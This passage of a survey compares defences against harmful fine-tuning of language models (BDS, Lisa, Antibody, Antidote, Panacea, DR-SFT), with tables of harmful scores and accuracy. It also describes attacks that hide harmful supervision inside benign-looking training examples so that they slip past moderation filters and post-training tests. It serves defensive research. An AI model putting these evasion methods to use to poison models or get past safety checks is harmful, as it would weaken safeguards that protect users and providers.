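| Method | Harmful score, p = 0.1 | Accuracy (%), p = 0.1 | Harmful score, p = 0.3 | Accuracy (%), p = 0.3 |
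|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 35.2 | 90.0 | 40.5 | 89.7 |
| SAFT | 27.6 | 91.3 | 29.6 | 90.9 |
| BDS | 1.2 | 93.7 | 1.2 | 93.3 |

At p = 0.1, filtering with the language model was no better than doing nothing, which gave a score of 33.7. Hu and colleagues attribute the high scores to harmful examples the detectors missed, and the lower accuracy to ordinary examples the detectors wrongly removed.

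A filter has to be very accurate. If a detector caught half of 100 harmful examples in an upload of 1,000, the remaining 50 would still make an undefended model answer about a fifth of harmful prompts unsafely. BDS weights each example instead of deciding whether to keep or remove it. When the classification is uncertain, the example keeps some of its weight, and the safe set counteracts part of the damage.

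Filtering also requires a threshold. If the provider removes the most suspicious 10% of every upload, it will discard good data from a clean upload and leave most of the harmful examples in an upload where p = 0.3. Softmax weights adjust to each upload without a threshold.

Better detectors would probably catch more openly harmful answers, which GPT-4 flagged reliably in experiments by Qi and colleagues. They might still miss data written to look harmless, as GPT-4 did.

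Selecting user data by its similarity to the safe set works poorly. Hu and colleagues tested DSIR, a method that favours user examples resembling a reference dataset, with the safe set as the reference. The harmful score on film reviews was 56.1, worse than with no defence. One likely reason is that the prompts in a safe set are harmful requests, so the user examples that most resemble them are also harmful requests. DSIR may therefore have selected the examples it was supposed to exclude.

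### Lisa: alternating between safe and user data

In Lisa (short for "lazy safety alignment"), a method introduced in 2024, the provider alternates between training for some steps on the safe set and for some steps on the user's data. In each phase, a penalty discourages the parameters from moving far from where the previous phase ended. Without the penalty, the model could forget its refusals while training on the user's data, then forget the user's task while training on the safe set.

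Lisa needs no harmful answers and does not try to distinguish harmful examples from ordinary ones. Each phase of training on the user's data therefore teaches the model some harmful behaviour, which the next phase on the safe set has to undo. Hu and colleagues argue that the provider would need more safe data for a more harmful upload, but would not know how harmful the upload is. Lisa's harmful score rises steadily from 14.5 at p = 0.05 to 39.1 at p = 0.2, which fits this argument.

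The penalty can also prevent the model from learning the user's task. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) used Lisa to fine-tune a model on 1,000 film-review examples. Its accuracy was only 33.7%, compared with 94.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Lisa's accuracy rose to 93.2% with 5,000 examples. Hu and colleagues got 92% from Lisa with 1,000 examples, so its accuracy seems to depend strongly on the settings. A provider with many customers can't easily tune the settings for each one.

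### Antibody: weighting that starts from a prepared model

Like BDS, Antibody gives each user example a weight, but it uses a different test of harmfulness. For a prompt x with the user's answer y, the provider calculates

r = log p(y | x) − log p(refusal | x)

where "refusal" is a general reply such as "I cannot fulfill your request". The score r is high if the model considers the user's answer much more likely than a refusal. A softmax over the current batch turns these scores into weights, and the provider recalculates them at every step.

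This comparison handles difficult but harmless examples better than loss alone does. Suppose the answer to a hard mathematics problem and a harmful answer both have a log-probability of −10. Their losses are equal, so a rule that used only loss would give them the same weight. For the mathematics problem, a refusal is even less likely, at −14, so the score is 4. For the harmful request, a refusal is more likely, at −6, so the score is −4. In a batch of only these two examples, the mathematics problem gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

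Nguyen and colleagues also prepare the model before any upload arrives, and this part of Antibody does use harmful answers. They collected 4,972 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. At each step of the alignment stage, the developer simulates one attack step, as in Booster, and then changes the original parameters to reduce

L_align(θ) + λₜ [h(θ) − h(θ′)] + λ_refusal · L_refusal(θ′)

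Here θ′ is the parameters after the attack step, h is the loss on the harmful answers, and L_align is the ordinary loss on refusals. The term in square brackets is Booster's penalty. L_refusal is the loss on general refusals after the attack step, and reducing it trains the model to keep preferring a refusal even after some harmful training. The weights in the later stage depend on this preference.

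Antibody is therefore a simulation-based defence with a second stage that examines the user's data. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that its alignment update becomes Booster's if λₜ is constant and the refusal term is left out. They instead calculate λₜ at each step:

λₜ = max{0, ξ − (∇S · ∇L_align)/‖∇S‖²}

where S is the term in square brackets and ξ is 5. If ordinary safety training is already reducing S quickly, λₜ falls, and it can reach zero. If the two gradients are at right angles, λₜ is 5, the same as Booster's default.

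The table shows the effect of adding each part in turn, for Llama-2-7B with school mathematics as the user's task and p = 0.2.

| Defence | Harmful score | Fine-tuning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.94 | 10.90 |
| With the penalty on attack steps | 13.02 | 16.00 |
| With the weights on user data as well | 4.44 | 13.83 |
| With the refusal term as well (Antibody) | 1.24 | 15.07 |

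The weights made a large difference in a model that had already been trained against simulated attacks. A provider without harmful answers could use them after ordinary safety training instead, since the score requires only the user's data and some standard refusals, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test how well that would work.

Antibody did nearly as well with film reviews (1.48) and news articles (1.24). It was much weaker on general instruction-following, with a harmful score of 24.18, compared with 11.44 for Lisa and 39.48 for the undefended model. Training on that task ran for 100 passes instead of 20, which may have given the harmful examples more opportunity to take effect. Antibody also began to fail at higher learning rates.

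Nguyen and colleagues kept their safety-training, attack and test data separate, which makes their scores more trustworthy than those from the overlapping BeaverTails subset. They did not test BDS, so there is no direct comparison between it and Antibody, but they tested the simpler combination of Booster before the upload and Lisa afterwards. Averaged over film reviews, news and mathematics, the combination scored 1.84 on Llama-2-7B and 2.72 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.32 and 4.71 for Antibody. The two older methods together were about as safe as Antibody, although accuracy on Llama was nearly three points lower.

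Preparing the model for Antibody took 5.81 hours, compared with 1.00 hour for ordinary safety training, but the developer does this only once. Computing the weights increased the time for each user's job from 0.26 to 0.46 hours, because the model has to evaluate a refusal as well as the user's answer for every example.

### Antidote: zeroing parameters after training

A provider can also let the user's fine-tuning job finish and then repair the model. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues designed Antidote for this (it is unrelated to the AntiDote of Sanyal and colleagues). They had found that Vaccine, RepNoise, Lisa and another defence, LDIFS, all became less effective when the user's job had a higher learning rate or more passes through the data, which some tasks need for good accuracy. A repair that starts from the finished model should depend less on the training settings.

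Antidote tries to find the parameters that matter most for harmful answers and sets them to zero. To do this, the provider runs a set of harmful prompts with harmful answers through the fine-tuned model. Each parameter gets an importance score, which is its absolute size multiplied by the typical size of the input that it acts on:

importanceⱼ = average of |wⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Here wⱼ is the parameter and Xⱼ is its input. For example, a parameter of 0.5 with an input of size 2 scores 1.0, while a parameter of 0.1 with an input of size 8 scores 0.8. The provider then zeroes the highest-scoring 20%, or 5% when the user's task is mathematics. The repair takes a single pass with no further training.

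Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues tested Antidote under demanding conditions, with 5,000 user examples and a learning rate ten times as high as in the BDS experiments. With p = 0.2, Antidote reduced the harmful score from 79.4 to 64.6 and accuracy on film reviews from 95.2% to 93.4%. With p = 0.5, the harmful score after the repair was almost the same, 64.5, so the more harmful upload did not make the result worse. In both cases, the repaired model still answered nearly two thirds of harmful prompts unsafely. After fine-tuning on clean data, the harmful score was 52.9 with Antidote and 52.3 without it.

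The effect may be limited partly because the importance score does not single out parameters specific to harmful answers. A parameter used to write any English sentence will also score highly on harmful text. Zeroing more parameters might remove more of the harmful behaviour, but it would presumably also worsen performance on the user's task.

### Panacea: a perturbation that raises harmful loss

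In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) first tried to repair a fine-tuned model by adding random noise to its parameters. This lowered the harmful score but made the model much worse at the user's task. They then looked for a change to the parameters that would suppress harmful answers without hurting performance on the task.

Panacea calculates this change from harmful answers. With h as the loss on these answers and ρ as the length of the change, the provider computes

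ε = ρ∇h(θ)/‖∇h(θ)‖

This reverses an attack step by moving the parameters in the direction that makes harmful answers less probable. The provider recalculates ε at every step of the user's fine-tuning job and adds the last ε to the finished model.

The provider also changes how the model trains, so that the final change will have more effect. With g as the loss on the user's data, each update reduces

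g(θ) − λ[h(θ + ε) − h(θ)]

The term in brackets is how much ε would raise the harmful loss, and training is meant to make it large. The provider must therefore start using Panacea before the job begins, so it is not purely a repair. The expression does not directly protect the user's task after the provider adds ε, because g applies to the model without ε. Whether the model still performs the task well must be tested experimentally.

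Wang and colleagues tested the defence with school mathematics as the task and harmful fractions from 0 to 0.25. It lowered the average harmful score from 45.2 to 23.7, and average accuracy was 16.3%, compared with 16.0% without the defence. The protection weakened as the harmful fraction increased, with the harmful score rising from 9.9 at a fraction of 0.05 to 46.3 at 0.25.

### Which late defences need harmful answers

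The table shows how many harmful answers the researchers gave each defence, not counting those in the user's upload.

| Defence | Harmful answers | What the provider uses them for |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa | None | – |
| BDS | None | – |
| Antibody | 4,972 | Simulating attack steps before the upload arrives |
| Antidote | 2,000 | Finding parameters to zero after training |
| Panacea | 1,000 | Calculating a change to the parameters during training |

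Antidote and Panacea do not simulate an attack, because neither trains the model to withstand harmful fine-tuning steps. But both still require the provider to have harmful answers. As with Booster, the tests cannot show whether the repair would work against harmful data from another source, because the researchers took the harmful answers for both the repair and the attack from BeaverTails.

A provider is better placed than a developer to obtain attack data because it has the user's upload. It could fine-tune with BDS, collect the examples with the lowest final weights, check them by hand, and use the harmful ones to repair the model. These examples would come from the attack itself, so there would be no mismatch of source, but the provider would still lack any harmful examples that BDS missed.

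## What does a defence gain and lose by not simulating attacks?

A defender who doesn't simulate attacks doesn't have to guess what harmful data a user will upload, and usually doesn't have to collect harmful answers. But the simulation-free methods that preserve refusals best rely on examining the user's data, so only a provider that runs the training can use them.

Simulating attacks and using the customer's upload are separate choices for a defence, although published comparisons often mix them up. Antibody simulates attacks and uses the upload, while Vaccine does neither.

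| Method | Harmful answers needed | Safe set needed | User's data seen | Usable for open-weight models | When the defender pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Once, before release |
| RepNoise | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Once, before release |
| CTRAP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Once, before release |
| TAR | Yes, or text on the dangerous subject | Only to protect refusals | No | Yes | Once, before release |
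| Vaccine | No | Yes | No | Yes | Once, before release |
| Pre-training filter | No, but labelled examples of dangerous text | No | No | Yes | Once, before pre-training |
| Lisa | No | Yes | Yes | No | For every job |
| BDS | No | Yes | Yes | No | For every job |
| Antibody | Yes | Yes | Yes | First stage only | Once, and again for every job |
| Antidote | Yes | No | No, only the fine-tuned model | No | For every job |

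A "yes" for open-weight models means only that the protection comes with the published parameters. A determined attacker may still be able to remove it.

### Control over the training

BDS, Lisa and Antidote can't protect a downloaded model, because an attacker who runs the fine-tuning job has no reason to apply them. Hossain and colleagues therefore focus on alignment-stage defences, which a provider can also combine with defences applied later.

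A developer who prepares a defence early cannot adjust it to a particular attack. Nguyen and colleagues call such protection static and warn that it may fail against long training or high learning rates. When they increased the user's training from 10 passes to 100, Booster's harmful score rose considerably, while Antibody's stayed below 10. Vaccine does not simulate attacks but is just as static as Booster, so leaving out the simulation does not by itself make a defence adaptive.

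A provider that controls the training could also use that control for purposes unrelated to safety. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their weighting method to favour examples with a particular ideological stance, and the customer would then get a model trained on a slanted version of their data.

### One-off and repeated costs

Suppose that safety training takes n₁ steps and the user's job takes n₂ steps. Let f be the work of computing one gradient for the model, and w the much smaller work of updating the weights on the user's examples. Hu and colleagues estimate the costs as

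Booster: 3n₁f once, then n₂f for each job

BDS: n₂(f + w) for each job

By this estimate, Booster adds no time to the customer's job and BDS adds almost none. However, the estimate leaves out the time BDS spends on safe examples, although Hu and colleagues include those examples in their memory estimate.

They also measured the costs directly.

| Method | Time for 20 passes (hours) | Peak memory (GB) | GPU |
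|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.61 | 25.3 | A100, 40 GB |
| BDS | 0.64 | 25.4 | A100, 40 GB |
| Booster | 1.95 | 57.9 | H100, 80 GB |

From these figures, Hu and colleagues conclude that BDS trains three times as fast as Booster with less than half the memory. They don't state which stage of Booster they timed, but it was presumably the safety training, since by their own analysis Booster adds no overhead to the user's job. If so, the table compares Booster's safety training, which the developer runs once, with BDS's training, which the provider runs for every customer.

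It is fairer to compare the total extra time over many jobs. Booster took 1.32 more hours of safety training than the ordinary method, while BDS added 0.03 hours to each job. On these figures, Booster adds less time in total after 44 jobs of this size. If the safe examples doubled the work of each job, BDS would add about 0.61 hours per job, and Booster would add less time in total from the third job. The measurements come from different GPUs, so both results are rough.

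A company that trains language models can easily afford an hour or two of computing, but collecting attack data and choosing the settings may cost more. BDS is easier to set up in one respect, because its harmful score stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 when Hu and colleagues varied the initial weights from 0.001 to 10. A poor choice of step length made Booster worse than no defence.

### Aiming at one capability

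A simulated attack set determines which ability the defence makes hard to learn. TAR, for example, targets biosecurity or cybersecurity depending on the texts in the set.

Vaccine, Lisa and BDS offer no comparable way to target knowledge. They preserve the refusals in the safe set, so a developer can choose which requests the model should refuse but not which subjects it should be unable to learn. For example, a user might upload passages from virology textbooks. The passages contain no request that a safe model would refuse, and the model may already predict them well. BDS would then be unlikely to reduce their weight much, and fine-tuning could teach the model more virology.

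Pre-training filtering can target a subject without simulating an attack, but it can't be applied to an already trained model. For such a model, a developer could try Circuit Breaking, which fine-tuning quickly undid, or a defence that simulates attacks, such as TAR, which lowered accuracy on other subjects.

### Harmful supervision hidden in benign samples

Defences that examine the user's data need a good safe set and some way to tell harmful training data from ordinary data. Needing a safe set is not much of a disadvantage, because Booster needs one too. When Hu and colleagues reduced the safe set from 1,000 examples to 100, Booster's harmful score rose from 8.3 to 62.2, while BDS's rose only from 1.2 to 1.7.

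The assumption that a defence can tell harmful data apart is more doubtful. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies uploads in which a single training example contains a legitimate task, such as a school mathematics problem, and also teaches the model to comply with a harmful request. A filter that must keep or reject the whole example has a harder decision, and rejecting it throws away useful data. Two moderation models blocked far fewer of these examples than of the same harmful material on its own.

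The researchers fine-tuned three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on such data. They compared Lisa, their own method DR-SFT, and Constrained SFT, which limits how far the model's predictions can move, especially for the first few tokens of an answer. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts for which GPT-4 judged the attack successful, averaged over the three models.

| Legitimate task and source of the harmful part | No defence | Lisa | Constrained SFT | DR-SFT |
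|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, examples from Qi and colleagues | 71.6 | 51.1 | 41.3 | 25.5 |
| Mathematics, BeaverTails | 50.6 | 39.0 | 40.5 | 16.1 |
| Summarising conversations, examples from Qi and colleagues | 83.5 | 70.2 | 77.2 | 55.0 |

The older defences helped, but they left the models unsafe. In these tests, every training example had a harmful part. When only 1% of the examples had one, the attack still succeeded 31.8% of the time on an undefended Qwen2.5-7B, 28.7% with Lisa and 16.3% with DR-SFT.

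Hiding the harmful material makes the attack stronger against some defences but not others. When An and colleagues trained the same models only on openly harmful examples from Qi and colleagues, the averages were 91.5% without a defence, 57.0% with Lisa, 18.9% with Constrained SFT and 2.6% with DR-SFT. The hidden version (first row of the table) did less damage than this to undefended models and slightly less to models with Lisa, but more than twice as much to models with Constrained SFT and about ten times as much to models with DR-SFT. The comparison is rough because the amount of training also differed, but the pattern makes sense. Lisa does not involve locating the harmful data, while Constrained SFT mainly guards the start of an answer, and the hidden harmful text may come later.

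An and colleagues did not test BDS, but its weights would probably be less useful here because it gives each example a single weight. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens of mathematics with an average loss of 0.3 and 50 harmful tokens with an average loss of 2.5. The average loss over the whole answer is 0.74, much closer to that of an ordinary example than to that of an openly harmful one. If every example in the upload were like this, the losses would be similar and the weights would stay nearly equal. Training on the safe set would still give some protection. The researchers did not test Booster either, so their results don't show that simulating attacks beforehand would work better.

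A variant of the attack also hides the damage from a provider who tests the finished model. With no defence, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 1.8% of harmful prompts when they were presented alone, but 85.5% when they were accompanied by the kind of mathematics question used in training. With Lisa, the figures were 0.9% and 71.8%.

### Why the proposed defence needs harmful answers again

DR-SFT evaluates each token separately. The provider keeps two reference models, one with its safety training intact and one that lost it through harmful fine-tuning. If the unsafe model assigns a token a much higher probability than the safe model does, the token is probably part of a harmful answer.

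Let p₊ be the probability that the safe model gives to the next token in the user's data, and p₋ the probability from the unsafe model. At the settings An and colleagues used, training on that token has approximately the weight

min{1, 2p₊/(p₊ + p₋)}

If the safe and unsafe models both give a token a probability of 0.4, its weight is 1 and training on it proceeds normally. If the safe model gives it 0.01 and the unsafe model 0.39, the weight is 0.05. The model being trained can therefore learn the mathematics in an example while learning little from the harmful part.

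DR-SFT acts on the user's data, as BDS does, but it relies on a simulated attack. An and colleagues made its unsafe reference model by fine-tuning a copy of the safe one on 2,500 harmful answers, then used this attacked copy as a detector.

It also has the familiar problem of coverage. An and colleagues warn that the unsafe model may not differ enough from the safe one if the attacker uses kinds of harm missing from the 2,500 answers. The number of answers matters less. In a test with openly harmful BeaverTails data, cutting the answers from 2,500 to 500 raised the attack's success rate only from 14.3% to 15.1%, though cutting them to 250 raised it to 19.8%. In the worst case with hidden data, the attack succeeded 75.4% of the time with the defence and 90.0% without one.

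The extra computation is modest. On four H200 GPUs, training the unsafe reference model took 62 seconds and scoring about 8,000 mathematics examples took 52 seconds. The provider trains the reference model once but has to score every new upload.

### Accuracy, refusals and general ability

Neither family has a consistent advantage in learning the customer's task. In Hu and colleagues' comparison on film reviews, fine-tuning accuracy averaged 93.8% with BDS and 93.0% with Booster. Ordinary safety training reached only 81.5% on clean data. Hu and colleagues attribute BDS's better result to learning safety and the task together. That can't be the whole explanation, because Booster teaches safety before the task and still reached 92.9% on clean data.

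Nguyen and colleagues tested several defences on film reviews, news, mathematics and general instruction-following. Average accuracy on the customer's task was 62.6% with no defence. Booster, which simulates attacks, raised it to 65.2%, while Lisa and Vaccine, which do not, lowered it to 61.0% and 60.0%.

These figures don't show whether a model has lost abilities that the customer's task does not use. Hossain and colleagues tested for such losses with MMLU-Pro. Booster lowered the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, or by 0.08 after they tuned its settings. T-Vaccine lowered the Llama models' scores far more, from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, which is no better than guessing. Methods that don't train against attack steps can therefore also cause severe loss of general ability.

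Hu and colleagues report accuracy only on the customer's task, so the effect of BDS on general ability is unknown. Any loss of general ability would affect only customers who fine-tune, whereas a defence applied before release affects everyone who uses the model.

The evidence on excessive refusals is also one-sided, because BDS is the only defence that Hu and colleagues tested on harmless prompts with alarming words. It fully refused about a fifth of them. Booster also trains on harmful prompts paired with refusals, so it might have the same problem.

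### How fair the comparisons are

BDS has much lower harmful scores than Booster in Hu and colleagues' tests, but it also has more information. Booster's designers had to fix the model's parameters before the upload existed, while BDS adjusts to the examples in it. For a defence d and an upload D, let H(d, D) be the harmful score after fine-tuning. Then

E[ min H(d, D) ] ≤ min E[ H(d, D) ]

where E is the average over possible uploads and each minimum is over the available defences. On the left, the defender chooses a defence after seeing the upload. On the right, the defender must choose one for all uploads.

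For example, suppose two kinds of upload are equally common. One defence scores 5 against the first kind and 60 against the second, and another does the reverse. A developer who must choose in advance gets an average of 32.5 with either. A provider who can identify the kind of upload before choosing gets 5 every time with the same two defences, so the difference of 27.5 comes entirely from when the choice is made.

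In Antibody, the weights that Nguyen and colleagues put on the user's data cut the harmful score from 13.0 to 4.4 without using any additional harmful answers. The improvement therefore came from examining the upload and controlling how the model learned from it.

Comparing defences that act at the same stage is more informative. Booster and Vaccine both act before the upload, but only Booster simulates attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests at p = 0.2, the average harmful score over the four tasks was 19.0 for Booster, 40.9 for Vaccine and 33.6 for ordinary safety training. Simulation helped a great deal there, although the attack data came from the same source as the simulated attack set. Lisa and BDS both act on the upload without simulating attacks, and BDS did much better in Hu and colleagues' tests.

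A defence with access to the user's uploaded data does not necessarily perform better. The next table gives harmful scores from Nguyen and colleagues for Llama-2-7B when the user's task is school mathematics.

| Harmful fraction p | Ordinary safety training | Booster | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 15.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.15 | 19.1 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
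| 0.2 | 23.9 | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| 0.25 | 27.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |

Booster did better when 5% or 10% of the upload was harmful, and Lisa did better from 15% upwards. Lisa kept training on the safe set during the job, while Booster's protection was set before the job and weakened during it. Booster was also more accurate at the mathematics, averaging 16.2% against 9.4% for Lisa.

Small differences in set-up can change such results. Hu and colleagues' main figures for Booster match those in the Booster paper, so they probably did not run it again. Booster had 5,000 safe examples in that paper, while BDS had 1,000, which makes the result for BDS more impressive. An and colleagues' set-up, by contrast, put the older defences at a disadvantage. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, openly harmful training succeeded against Lisa 17.8% of the time when the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps, and 60.9% of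 the time when it did not. Against DR-SFT, it succeeded 2.1% of the time either way. An and colleagues left out the gradual start in most experiments to represent the worst an attacker could do, but in a fine-tuning service the provider sets the learning rate.

Most of the tests use BeaverTails, whose openly harmful answers make an attack easier to stop, both for defences that simulate attacks and for those that don't. An attack that used innocent-looking data from another source would be harder for both kinds to stop.

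The models are small too, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In preliminary tests with no added defence, Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples was at least as damaging to larger models as to smaller ones. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a harmfulness score of 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. There is much less evidence on defences for larger models, although Sanyal and colleagues' AntiDote reduced harmful answers from a model with 27 billion parameters.
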